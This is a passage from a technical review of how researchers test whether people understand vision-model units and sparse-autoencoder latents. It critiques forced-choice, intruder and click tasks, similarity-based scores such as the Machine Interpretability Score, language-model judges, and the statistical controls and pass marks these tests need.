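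They also call the medium task only slightly more difficult. But the collection is so large that thousands of photographs rank between the references and a medium query, even though the query is at the 99th percentile. If the references for channel 212 show awnings and deck chairs that fill the frame, a photograph ranked 12,800th might show a busy street with one small striped awning. A participant who has correctly understood the channel could easily overlook the awning.

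Accuracy fell for nearly every unit as the queries got harder, but a unit's score on easy queries was a poor guide to how far it would fall. People seemed to understand some units very well on easy queries but not on harder ones. Using easy trials to pick the most interpretable units is therefore a problem, because the top scorers may be units with unusually clear extremes. By mistake, only 63 of the 80 units were the same at every level of difficulty, but accuracy also fell rapidly among those 63 alone.

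The harder test could be unfair if a unit responds to different things at different strengths. If a unit responded very strongly to cats and moderately to cars, for example, the references would all show cats, and a participant would have no way of knowing that a car was the right answer. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel reasoned that the distribution of such a unit's activations should have several peaks. They plotted the distributions for 15 randomly chosen units of GoogLeNet and found that each had a single peak that tapered off smoothly. They concluded that the harder queries probably involve the same behaviour as the references.

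This defence is only partly convincing. The plots come from GoogLeNet, while the harder queries concerned two other networks. A single peak also doesn't rule out several features. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, its activations can still form one peak with a long tail, because most photographs contain neither and the activations for the two may overlap. Polysemantic units may therefore explain part of the drop. Even if they do, the high score would still overstate understanding, because participants who have seen only cats have an incomplete idea of the unit.

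There may also be less to understand at moderate activations. An activation at the 85th percentile may come from faint textures, shading and interference from other features, which no simple idea of the unit would cover. People might then understand well what activates a unit strongly and still fail the harder test. Borowski and colleagues had warned that their results might not carry over to less extreme queries. A high score on an easy test shows that people can tell a unit's strongest activations from its weakest, but not that they can predict its behaviour.

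### Answering from resemblance alone

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a short calculation, the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS). It answers the same trials by comparing pictures:

1. For each unit, assemble 20 trials as if for people. Each has nine strongly activating references (E⁺), nine weakly activating ones (E⁻), a strongly activating query (q⁺) and a weakly activating query (q⁻).
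2. Measure how similar each query is to each reference. The researchers used DreamSim, a measure of image similarity that combines several vision models and that its developers tuned to match human judgements.
3. Average the nine similarities between a query q and a set of references E. Call the result s(q, E).
4. For each query, subtract its average similarity to the weakly activating references from its average similarity to the strongly activating ones:

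$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

5. Convert the difference between the two queries into a probability of answering correctly:

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

6. Average p over the 20 trials.

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and a difference of zero gives 0.5. The constant α controls how quickly p moves away from 0.5 as the difference grows. It was the only number the researchers fitted to the human scores, using 5% of the units. Once the images are chosen, the calculation doesn't use the unit's activations, a description of the feature or a guess about what it might be.

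An invented trial for channel 212 shows what drives the answer:

| Query | Similarity to strongly activating references | Similarity to weakly activating references | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Misty lake | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.40 |

The difference between the two values of Δ is 0.55, so p is above 0.5 and the calculation favours the zebra. Only 0.20 of this comes from the zebra's greater resemblance to the deck chairs and awnings, and the other 0.35 comes from the lake's greater resemblance to the foggy hills. The formula therefore includes choice by elimination, and would favour the zebra even if both queries resembled the strongly activating references equally.

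The MIS tracks human scores closely. Across individual units in the nine-model study, the correlation was 0.80. Each unit's human score is noisy because it rests on only about 30 answers, and the researchers estimated that even a perfect predictor would reach only 0.82. Across whole models, the correlation was 0.98. That figure may be somewhat inflated, because it covers 14 experimental conditions, with two of the models tested in several settings. If those settings include the harder queries, they would spread the scores out and raise the correlation.

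The researchers also used the MIS to predict how well people would do on units that nobody had yet tested on people. They chose the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring of these units in each of two networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The average MIS was 0.99 for the high group in both networks, and 0.63 and 0.59 for the low groups. They then ran the standard task with 236 online participants. People did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores, with randomly chosen units in between. The correlation between the MIS and the new human scores was 0.85. This is stronger evidence than a fit to existing data, because the researchers computed the MIS before collecting any answers.

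Klindt and colleagues also simulated the forced-choice task, but they compared the queries only with the strongly activating references, so their program could not rule out a query because it resembled the weakly activating ones. The program chose the query that most closely matched any single reference, which suits polysemantic units better than averaging similarity across the references. If eight references show cats and one shows a car, a new picture of a car has one close match but a low average similarity.

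They measured similarity with LPIPS, an older method based on a network trained to classify images. In the early layers of a ResNet-50, its choices agreed moderately with people's, with an area under the curve of up to 0.71 (0.5 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was worse in later layers. The MIS also depends on a good measure of similarity. When Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced DreamSim with LPIPS, the correlation for individual units fell from 0.80 to about 0.5, although the correlation for whole models barely changed.

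Klindt and colleagues found that simulated accuracy was often at its ceiling, so they preferred a simpler measure, the interpretability index. This is the average similarity between pairs of a unit's five most strongly activating images, and it uses no queries. They tried three definitions of similarity: average colour, LPIPS, and whether two images had the same label. Directions found by grouping similar activations did better in the simulated task than individual neurons under all three definitions, with the largest advantage for colour. Accuracy again fell for both neurons and directions when the images came from a narrower range of activations.

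### What the task measures if a similarity score can pass it

The agreement between the MIS and human scores shows that people could pass the standard task by matching pictures, but not that they do. Units whose strongest images look alike are also likely to be easier to understand, so the two scores would correlate even if every participant formed and tested ideas about the feature. Some units also had a much higher or lower MIS than human score, but with so few human answers per unit, it is hard to know which of these differences are real.

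Matching can draw on content as well as colour and texture. DreamSim's developers tuned it on human judgements, and the vision models behind it are sensitive to all three. If matching gives people an intuitive grasp of a unit, the unit is interpretable by Paulo and Belrose's definition.

General resemblance can lead participants to the wrong query. Suppose the queries for channel 212 are a zebra, which activates the channel, and a plain deck chair, which does not. The chair looks much more like the references, several of which show deck chairs on beaches. A participant who matches pictures by general resemblance will choose the chair, while one who has noticed the bold stripes will choose the zebra. The standard task seldom distinguishes these participants because its wrong queries, like the misty lake, usually look little like the references.

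This affects how to read the MIS results for larger collections of units. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel computed the score for more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. They estimate that testing that many units with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. Better classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5, whereas the human experiments had found no clear relationship between classification accuracy and interpretability.

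A cautious interpretation is that the extreme images of better classifiers are less visually consistent. The scores include correct answers reached by elimination, and the human baselines for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 differ by more than half the range of scores across the 835 models, so correcting for elimination could change the ranking considerably. The scores fell when the researchers recomputed them with queries from the 2nd and 98th percentiles, as expected from the human data.

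They also computed the MIS for SAE latents, with mixed results. In one layer of GoogLeNet, where the original channels already averaged 0.912, the latents offered no strong benefit. In a layer of a ResNet-50, the average rose from 0.854 to 0.922 with latents. The comparison with human scores covered only ordinary units, so it is less certain that the MIS predicts how well people would do on latents.

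Even before training, a ResNet-50 with random weights had an average MIS above chance. Judging from their extreme images, many of its units depended heavily on colour. A participant who notices that such a unit responds most strongly to reddish pictures has understood something true about it, but the high score is not evidence that the network has learned a meaningful feature. The average rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suspect that the network first learns simple detectors of colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex and less obvious features.

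They also warn against optimising networks for the score, because this could produce models that score well but remain obscure to people. The score uses only the 200 most and 200 least activating photographs for each unit, about 0.03% of the training set. Training could make the photographs within each group look alike and leave the unit's response to everything else as confusing as before.

*AutoPsych*, a conference poster by Issa, Liu and Klindt (2026), extends the approach by replacing human participants with similarity models such as DreamSim and LPIPS in an odd-one-out task. The task measures the "perceptual consistency" of the inputs that most activate a neuron or SAE latent. That term is more modest than "interpretability" and more accurate for all of these scores. The poster's other benchmark measures how diverse a set of units is, as a rough guide to how many distinct concepts the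 set covers. This second benchmark fills a gap, because an SAE with a thousand latents that all responded to blue sky would score extremely well on consistency alone.

Issa and colleagues say that their method needs no written descriptions and could also work for text and biological data. But their abstract reports no comparison with human answers on the new tasks. DreamSim's success with photographs doesn't guarantee that a similarity model for sentences would predict what readers understand.

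### Controls for a forced-choice study

The table lists controls that would separate understanding from the other sources of a high score. All of them keep the two-option format.

| Control | Change to the standard trial | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| No references | Remove both sets of references | How much the queries give away |
| Uninformative references | Replace the strongly activating references with mid-ranked ones | How much elimination contributes |
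| Strongly activating references only | Remove the weakly activating set | How well people do without examples to eliminate by |
| Graded queries | Take queries from several percentiles | How far understanding extends beyond the extremes |
| Similar-looking alternatives | Choose a wrong query that resembles the strongly activating references | Whether people have found the feature or only a general resemblance |
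| Similarity baseline | Answer the same trials with DreamSim and with average colour | What matching alone can achieve |
| Untrained network | Test units from the same design with random weights | Whether the score depends on anything the network learned |

A study that compares models needs the uninformative-reference control for every model, because one model's baseline is a poor guide to another's. The control should use the same units, instructions and feedback as the main task, since feedback may teach people to answer by elimination. The study should report the raw score, the baseline and both corrections, so that readers can see whether the ranking of models depends on which correction is used.

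Cost is a weak reason to leave this control out. Participants in the nine-model study each received $2.79 for 40 trials and some practice. At that rate, paying the 62 people in Colin and colleagues' control for ResNet-50 would cost about $173, plus fees and payments to participants who fail the quality checks. Graded queries cost more because each level of difficulty needs its own trials, but two or three levels are enough to show whether accuracy drops sharply just below the extremes. Publishing the queries' activations along with their percentiles also helps, since the same percentile can mean a clear response in one unit and almost none in another.

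Colin and colleagues went further and dropped the second query, asking people to point to the feature or describe it. Researchers who want to keep the forced choice can make the wrong answer more tempting by choosing, from photographs that barely activate the unit, those most similar to the strongly activating references. For channel 212, this might turn up the plain deck chair. They should then run DreamSim on the finished trials to check that matching by similarity fails. If DreamSim scores 50% or less and people do clearly better, the general resemblance that DreamSim measures cannot explain their success.

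## Intruder tasks that ask which example does not belong

In an intruder task, the participant sees a handful of examples together, all but one of which activate the unit, and picks the exception. There are no separate references, as there are in a two-alternative forced choice. Most human tests of units in text models are intruder tasks.

### Words and topics

The task comes from research on topic models, statistical models that find recurring themes in large collections of documents. A topic assigns a probability to every word, and the model treats each document as a mixture of topics. Researchers usually judged these models by how well they predicted the words of unseen documents, and assumed that the topics meant something to people. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested that assumption in *Reading Tea Leaves*.

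In the word intrusion task, participants see six words in random order. Five are the most probable words in one topic. The sixth, the intruder, has a low probability in that topic but a high one in another, so that it doesn't stand out just for being rare. Given dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, most people pick apple. If the topic's words have nothing in common, people have to guess and find the intruder about 17% of the time.

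A topic's score, which Chang and colleagues call model precision, is the share of participants who find the intruder:

$$MP_k = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbf{1}(i_{k,s} = \omega_k)$$

Here S is the number of participants, i is the word that participant s chose for topic k, and ω is the intruder. The term inside the sum is 1 if i and ω match and 0 if they don't.

Topic intrusion tests whether the model assigns sensible topics to a document. Participants read the document's title and opening sentences and see four topics, each represented by eight words. Three are the topics with the largest shares of the document according to the model, and the intruder is a random topic with a small share. The score, the topic log odds, penalises some mistakes more than others:

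$$TLO_d = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(\log \theta_{d,j_*} - \log \theta_{d,j_s}\right)$$

where θ is a topic's share of document d, j∗ is the intruder and j with subscript s is the participant's choice. Suppose the intruder's share is 1%. A participant who picks it contributes 0, which is the best possible result. One who picks a topic with a 2% share contributes −0.7 (using natural logarithms), and one who picks a topic with a 40% share contributes −3.7. An equivalent for sparse autoencoders would show one text and four latents, and ask which latent the text does not activate.

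Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model on newspaper and encyclopedia articles, with eight online workers for each task. The correlated topic model usually predicted unseen documents best, but its topics generally scored worst in the tests with people. Across the models, better statistical fit tended to go with lower model precision. The correlated topic model may have scored worse partly because its intruders were harder to spot. It learns which topics tend to occur together, and Chang and colleagues suggest that some of its intruders may have come from closely related topics.

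One of their examples also shows that a topic can score low even when it has a clear theme. The top words of a political topic were committee, legislation, proposal, republican and taxis. Seven of the eight participants picked "taxis", which belonged to the topic, so the topic's precision was at most 12.5%, below chance. They agreed because the other four words shared a clear theme. A study should therefore record which option people chose as well as whether they were right.

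Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, used word intrusion to test a sparse autoencoder, years before these became a common tool for studying language models. They trained it on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of 300 numbers, to produce 1,000 sparse dimensions. Each trial showed the top four words of one dimension and an intruder. For two sets of embeddings, the majority answer of three online workers was correct for 68% and 75% of the sparse dimensions, against 23% and 26% of the original ones. Guessing would give 20%.

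That gap is too large to be explained by details of the scoring, but the majority vote does raise the absolute figures. If each worker were right 60% of the time and the errors were independent and evenly spread, the majority answer would be right 72% of the time. The researchers had also tuned the autoencoder to do well on an automatic measure of coherence, which gives it an advantage in a test of coherence.

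### Texts that activate an SAE latent

Paulo and Belrose adapted the task to latents from SmolLM2, a small language model. They used short passages because many latents activate on several tokens (words or pieces of words) in a passage. They built each trial as follows:

1. Divide the texts that activate the latent into ten groups by strength of activation, and choose one group at random.
2. Draw four texts of 32 tokens from that group.
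3. Draw an intruder from texts that activate other latents but not this one.
4. Highlight the activating tokens in the four texts. In the intruder, highlight randomly chosen tokens, as many as the other texts have on average (rounded down).
5. Shuffle the five texts and ask which is the intruder.

Someone guessing at random would pick the intruder 20% of the time. The four activating texts always come from the same tenth of the activation range, so the researchers could measure how well people do with both weak and strong activations.

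Across 56 latents, people found the intruder in 65% of trials, and in 78% when the texts came from the top tenth of activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Paulo and Belrose later extended the test to 105 latents and found nearly the same averages, 64% and 78%. Accuracy was lowest for the weakest activations but still well above chance. This is good evidence that people can recognise many latents without a written explanation, and not only from the texts that activate them most strongly.

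However, the raters were the two researchers themselves, who knew how SAEs behave and how the trials were made, so their scores may be a poor guide to how other readers would do. They also saw the same latents repeatedly and could learn them along the way, although they shuffled the order to limit this. Each latent had only about 10 to 20 trials. With ten trials, a latent that a rater would get right 70% of the time in the long run has a 15% chance of scoring above 80%, so some of the latents in the top third are probably there by luck.

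On a separate set of 40 latents, the two raters' scores correlated at 0.87. This is encouraging, but each latent had only three to five trials, and two colleagues who designed the task together are likely to agree more than strangers would.

### Language models as judges

Paulo and Belrose tested whether a language model could replace the human raters. They regard human judgement as the gold standard and accept a model's scores only if those scores correlate strongly with human ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 50 trials for each of the 56 latents. The rank correlation between its scores and the human scores was 0.85, and it was 0.83 in the larger sample.

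The model mostly scored latents lower than people did. Paulo and Belrose found this reassuring, because it suggests that the model wasn't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see. But people may also have scored latents higher because they could remember a latent from earlier trials, while the model started afresh each time, or because they were better at noticing odd highlighting.

A high correlation means that the model and the raters rank the latents similarly, but their accuracy can still differ. The correlation also depends on which model and rater are compared. On the set of 40 latents, Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one rater's and 0.69 with the other's. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, found the intruder only 27% of the time, and its scores correlated at 0.64 with the human scores for the original 56 latents.

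A method that needs less compute predicted human intruder scores about as well as a language model did. It measures whether a text that activates the latent is closer in meaning to other activating texts than to non-activating ones, much as the Machine Interpretability Score does for photographs. Its correlation with human scores was 0.42 with an off-the-shelf similarity model and 0.78 after Paulo and Belrose trained a similarity model on about 300 other latents. So resemblance between texts probably explains a good deal of human performance in this task too.

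When a language model is the judge, the setup can matter more than the choice of model. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the intruder task on latents from a model that predicts protein structure. As a check, they included 20 latents that each respond to a known amino acid. When they limited the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to 16 tokens per answer, it scored 17%, which would suggest the latents were meaningless. With 512 tokens it scored 97%. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found that scores for written explanations of SAE latents also depended on how the evaluation was set up. Tests judged by a language model should therefore include some latents whose meaning is already known.

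### An intruder that differs only in strength

In a variation on this task, Paulo and Belrose used five texts that all activated the latent. Four came from one tenth of its activation range and the intruder from another. If a latent only detects whether a feature is present, strong and weak examples should look alike and accuracy should stay near 20%. If it measures a degree, such as how angry a text is, distant tenths should be easier to tell apart than neighbouring ones, whichever of the two the intruder comes from.

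The results matched neither prediction. Accuracy was 51% when four texts came from the top tenth and the intruder from the bottom, but about 13%, below chance, when the roles were reversed. This is probably because the strongly activating text is the clearest example of the pattern, so one of the four vaguer texts looks more out of place. Paulo and Belrose concluded that most of the latents can't be both monosemantic and simply on or off.

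The experiment used Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and had no human participants, so its results are weak evidence about what human readers would notice. The experiment would be worth repeating with people.

### Highlighting that gives the answer away

The random highlighting may have made Paulo and Belrose's main task too easy. In four of the texts, the highlights mark what the latent responded to, but the intruder's highlights are random. Paulo and Belrose observe that latents sometimes activate on several adjacent tokens, whereas random highlights are usually scattered and may fall on a comma or half a word. A rater could therefore identify the intruder by its senseless highlighting without working out what the latent responds to, and their paper includes no control for this.

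Jedryszek and Crook measured how serious the problem can be. Their examples were stretches of 33 amino acids, centred on the point where the latent was most active. When they highlighted random positions in the intruder, a simple rule that ignored the amino acids found it in 80% of trials by picking the stretch whose centre was not highlighted. When they instead copied the intruder's highlight positions from another stretch that activated the same latent, the rule's accuracy fell to 20.4%.

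The 80% figure depends on centring the examples, so it doesn't measure how much the highlights helped in Paulo and Belrose's task. But it is higher than the 65% their raters achieved, so it is worth checking whether the highlights helped.

In text, highlights placed at copied positions can still fall on meaningless tokens. It may be better to highlight the tokens in the intruder that activate another latent, one that usually activates on a similar number of tokens in a similar arrangement, so that the highlights mark real activations in all five texts.

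Researchers can also use control trials to measure how well participants can spot the intruder from its highlighting alone. Each trial contains five texts from five different latents, four with their genuine highlights and one with random highlights. The texts share no pattern, so participants can beat chance (20%) only by noticing which highlighting looks different. If they do, their accuracy in these trials is a better baseline for the main task than chance.

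### How the intruder sets the difficulty

The same latent can look easy or hard to understand depending on the intruder. Suppose a latent responds to units of measurement, and a participant sees these four texts, with the activating token in bold:

- whisk in 20 **grams** of butter
- the bridge is 300 **metres** long
- about 5 **litres** of rainwater
- a crate weighing 2 **tons**

The table shows how participants with three different ideas of the latent would do with three possible intruders.

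| Participant's idea | "she **laughed** and closed the door" | "the choir sang 12 **carols**" | "the **metre** of the sonnet is irregular" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts of anything | finds it | guesses | finds it |
| Words like "metre" and "gram" | finds it | finds it | guesses |
| Units of measurement | finds it | finds it | finds it |

The first intruder can't distinguish between the three ideas. Each harder one exposes a different mistake, so a good test needs more than one kind of hard intruder.

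Random intruders are nearly always easy ones. Paulo and Belrose required the intruder to activate other latents, but their SAEs keep 32 latents active on each token, so almost any text would qualify. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) explains that most latents are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so random texts that don't activate a given latent are very diverse and rarely contain the token that matters. These texts therefore can't be used to tell whether the latent responds to that token everywhere or only in certain contexts.

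Paulo, Mallen and colleagues suggest looking for harder examples among texts that activate latents whose directions are close to that of the latent being tested. Another method is to search for texts that resemble the ones that activate the latent but do not activate it. The software library delphi, documented under the title *Automated Interpretability*, has an option for this second method.

Some human evidence suggests that intruders are harder to find when they are closer in meaning to the topic. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) ran 330 word intrusion trials on topics from philosophy of science journals, with five philosophy students judging each trial. They matched the intruder's frequency to that of the topic's top words, but later found that intruders were closer in meaning to the topic for some topic models than for others. Accuracy fell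 slightly as this similarity rose (r = −0.145). Correcting for similarity didn't change which kind of topic model ranked first, but they recommend controlling it in advance.

In the protein study, similarity had a much larger effect. In 150 trials, the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid happened to be the same as in the other four examples. The judge was right in 15% of these, compared with 35% of the other trials for the same latents. The judge evidently relied on the amino acid's identity and not on its context.

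Very similar intruders can also be unfair. An SAE sometimes splits a feature between several latents, so that one responds to weights and another to distances. If the four activating texts include both grams and tons, "a walk of 5 miles" is a correct intruder for the weight latent, and a careful reader can find it. But if, for no evident reason, the latent doesn't respond to ounces, a reader can't tell from the four texts that a text about ounces is the intruder. The reader's failure is still informative, but it reflects how the SAE split the feature rather than careless reading. Researchers can see these cases by reporting accuracy separately for random and similar intruders.

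### A pass mark for a single latent

Researchers often want to count how many latents are interpretable, which requires a pass mark for each one. An exact binomial test gives the probability that someone who guesses on every trial would do at least this well. With n trials, k correct answers and a 20% chance of guessing correctly, it is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, 0.2^{\,i}\, 0.8^{\,n-i}$$

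Each term is the probability of exactly i correct guesses, and the sum covers every result from k upwards. Researchers usually reject guessing as an explanation when the sum is below 5%.

| Trials | Correct answers needed for p < 0.05 | As a percentage | Probability that a guesser reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 80% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 5 | 50% | 3.3% |
| 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 0.1% |
| 42 | 14 | 33.3% | 0.001% |
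| 54 | 17 | 31.5% | 0.0001% |

Jedryszek and Crook tested 141 latents with 24 to 54 trials each (median 42). They set the pass mark at 50% accuracy, which someone guessing would reach at most one time in a thousand. Seventeen latents passed, whereas 61 would have passed with a 5% significance test alone.

The 5% test checks whether there is any sign of a recognisable pattern, and given enough trials a latent can pass it even though the judge is wrong two times out of three. Some latents can also pass by luck. If all 141 were meaningless, up to about seven would pass. A fixed pass mark of 50% requires a useful but modest level of accuracy. With the correction for guessing, 50% correct means the judge recognised the intruder in (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 37.5% of trials and guessed in the rest. A sensible rule is to require both a minimum accuracy and a result that guessing can't explain, and to set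 both thresholds before collecting any answers.

The binomial test assumes that the trials are independent and that someone who doesn't understand the latent has a 20% chance of success. If three people judge the same five texts, their answers don't count as three independent trials, because all three will find the same intruders obvious. And if the highlighting reveals the intruder, even a perfect score shows only that someone noticed the highlighting. Replacing 0.2 in the formula with the accuracy measured in the control trials corrects for this.

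The 17 latents that passed also provide no direct evidence about human understanding, because the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6 rather than a person. It was instructed to consider the identity of the amino acids first. A rule that compared only which amino acids were highlighted was correct in 36% of trials, slightly more than the judge's 34%, and 16 of the 17 latents would also have passed under that rule. Jedryszek and Crook acknowledge both limits and call for human assessment.

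### Compared with a two-alternative forced choice

Guessing succeeds less often in a five-option intruder task than in a two-alternative forced choice, so each trial is more informative in one respect. Over ten trials, five correct answers are enough to reject guessing in the intruder task, while the forced choice requires nine. The intruder task also suits text, because reading five short passages is much quicker than reading 18 references and two queries.

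The raw scores of the two tasks aren't comparable because the chance of guessing correctly differs. Paulo and Belrose's raters scored 65% and participants in the nine-model vision study scored 80%, but after correction for guessing the figures are 56% and 60%. Converting both scores to d′ also puts them on one scale. Neither conversion accounts for the differences in materials and participants, or for the vision study's use of only extreme queries.

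Intruder tasks also avoid the kind of elimination that inflated the vision scores, because they show no weakly activating references. However, what Colin and colleagues call semantic grouping can make an intruder trial trivial, just as it can a forced-choice trial. For example, if four texts are about cooking and the fifth is about football, participants can answer correctly without looking at the highlighted words.

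Polysemantic units do worse in an intruder task. Suppose a neuron responds to cats and cars, and a trial shows three cats, a car and a tree. The tree is the intruder, but many people will pick the car, just as Chang and colleagues' participants picked "taxis". In a forced choice with both cats and cars among the references, the same people would easily choose a car over a tree. A low intruder score together with a high forced-choice score is therefore a sign that a unit may be polysemantic.

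Unless the wrong options are hard, neither task tests whether people overestimate how often the unit responds. One of the protein latents that passed the intruder test responds strongly only to the amino acid histidine, but to just 0.3% of all histidines. About half of these lie in a particular three-letter sequence found in certain enzymes. Another latent responds strongly to 98% of all tryptophans. A judge who looks only for a shared amino acid can pass the test for both latents, even though "tryptophan" is a nearly perfect description of the second and "histidine" is far too broad for the first. To reveal this difference, the test needs intruders with a highlighted histidine that doesn't activate the first latent.

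## Tasks that ask people to point to a feature or name it

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues test SAE latents from vision models with two tasks. To measure what they call localizability, they ask participants to click where the feature appears in a new photograph. To measure semanticity, they ask participants to describe the feature in words. Neither task has a wrong option that participants could rule out.

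### Clicking on the feature

Both tasks explain a latent by showing the participant a synthetic image made with Fel and colleagues' method, the nine photographs that activate the latent most strongly, and a heatmap of each photograph that marks the regions responsible. In the click task, a new photograph appears underneath. The instructions warn that the feature is not necessarily the main object.

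Suppose a latent responds to bold stripes, as channel 212 does, and the new photograph shows a man in a plain shirt eating lunch, with a striped awning in the top corner. Someone who understands the latent will click the awning, while someone who doesn't will probably click the man. Both would have chosen this photograph over one of a misty lake in a forced choice.

The answer key is a heatmap of the new photograph. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the method for explaining a classifier's decisions. A computer darkens random parts of the photograph, records how the network responds, and repeats this many times. Each pixel's value is roughly the average response when that pixel remained visible:

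$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

Here I is the photograph, Mᵢ is one of N random masks (1 where the photograph stays visible, 0 where it is dark), and λ is a pixel. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and 𝔼[M] is the average mask value. The function f gives the probability of a class for a classifier, or the latent's activation for an SAE latent.

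Colin and colleagues smooth the heatmap and find the percentile rank p of the clicked pixel, which is the share of pixels with an equal or lower value. They compare it with p_μ, the percentile rank of the heatmap's mean value. Their formula simplifies to

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the mean lies at the 70th percentile, a click at the 90th percentile scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.20/0.30 = 0.83. A click at the 35th percentile scores 0.5 × 0.35/0.70 = 0.25. A click on the mean scores 0.5, and a click on the highest value scores 1.

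### What a guesser would score

In the first version of their paper, from May 2026, Colin and colleagues stated that a random click scores 0.5 in expectation, whether the feature is focal or diffuse. This is wrong for most heatmaps. A click at a uniformly random position is equally likely to have any percentile rank. With probability p_μ it lands below the mean, where the scores average 0.25. Otherwise it lands above the mean, where they average 0.75. The expected score is therefore

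$$\mathbb{E}[s] = 0.25\,p_\mu + 0.75\,(1-p_\mu) = 0.75 - \frac{p_\mu}{2}$$

With the mean at the 70th percentile, this gives 0.40. A score of 0.5 marks the mean activation and equals the guessing score only when the mean is also the median. A heatmap with a small bright spot on a dim background has a mean well above its median, because the spot raises the mean but barely changes the median. The October revision drops the sentence about random clicks but still calls the scale "chance-anchored".

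| Percentile rank of the mean | Average score of random clicks | Median score of random clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60th | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 70th | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 80th | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 90th | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The last column matters because Colin and colleagues report each model's median score. Either way, random clicks score lower on focal features than on diffuse ones, the difference the formula should have removed. Suppose the mean typically lies at the 80th percentile in one model's heatmaps and at the 60th in another's. If people average 0.80 on both models, they are 45 points above guessing on the first and 35 on the second. In this study, the models with the highest scores tended to have the most focal heatmaps, so correcting for random clicks would probably widen the gaps between models.

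People who have no idea what the feature is are more likely to click the main object or the middle of the picture than a random spot, and such guesses can score well. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) used a similar "pointing game" to test heatmaps, counting a hit when the brightest point lay on the named object. Always pointing at the centre of the image was right 69.5% of the time on one collection of photographs and 27.7% on another.

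Colin and colleagues chose latents in a way that makes the main object a particularly good guess. They took one photograph from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories and, for each model, tested the three latents that contributed most to a classifier's prediction for that photograph. The latents that matter most for recognising a turtle will often respond to parts of the turtle. If this is more often true of some models than others, clicking the main object would give those models higher scores even when participants don't understand the latents. This error could favour the models with focal features, whereas random clicks work against them, so the net effect is unknown.

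Several controls would help, and the first three need no new participants:

- **Random clicks.** Calculate the guessing score for each heatmap and report its average for each model.
- **Centre and main-object clicks.** Score a click on the centre of every photograph, and another on the middle of its main object.
- **Swapped heatmaps.** Score each real click against the heatmap of another latent from the same model on the same photograph. If the score barely drops, people may be responding to the photograph more than to the latent. Pairs of latents that respond to the same region are no use here, because even a participant who understands both would score well on the swapped heatmap.
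- **Uninformative explanations.** Ask new participants to click after seeing mid-ranked photographs, as in the control for the forced-choice task.

### Heatmaps as the answer key

Petsiuk and colleagues explain why it would be a mistake to have people mark the right region by hand. A network may use grass to recognise a cow or a road to recognise a car, so a box drawn around the cow or the car records what a person would look at rather than what the network used.

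The place where a latent is most active can be misleading too. Vision transformers mix information across the whole image, so a latent can be active at one patch because of something elsewhere. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a latent they call "Despair" that was most active on a patch of floor, and they traced the activation to spilled pills in another part of the picture. They inspected the first 100 latents in each layer of a CLIP model and found this mismatch in about 14% of those in layer 22. Their judgements were subjective, but they give designers of click tasks a good reason not to use a plain activation map as the answer key, since a participant who correctly clicked the pills would get a low score.

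A RISE heatmap should mark the pills, because covering them reduces the activation. Methods that trace the cause of an activation also work for the class token, a summary of the whole image that many vision transformers compute. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) points out that the class token has no position in the picture, so its features have no activation map to click on.

RISE darkens patches of an image, which produces pictures unlike any in the network's training data and can introduce false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may mistake an oval region on a plain background for a balloon. Some latents also depend on a combination of parts, and a single click can't show whether the participant has understood that. Han and colleagues found a latent for roaring faces that needed the eyes and nose as well as the open mouth.

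Colin and colleagues checked their key against HSIC, another method that works by disturbing the image. They first treated the brightest point of each HSIC heatmap as a participant's click and scored it with RISE. Each model's median score was between 0.89 and 0.95, so the two methods locate features in largely the same places. They then rescored the real clicks with HSIC. Every model's score fell by 6 to 14 points, and the ranking changed somewhat (ρ = 0.71, p = 0.11).

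The second check is more independent because participants had studied RISE heatmaps before clicking. Scoring their clicks with RISE may therefore measure how well they learned the patterns RISE tends to produce, as well as how well they learned the feature.

### Describing the feature

In the second task, participants describe the feature in one sentence and rate their confidence in the description. Colin and colleagues selected about 300 latents per model, spread evenly over the range of click scores, and collected about three descriptions of each. The May version of the paper calls this task "nameability" and scores only how well a description fits the images. The October version adds a score for agreement.

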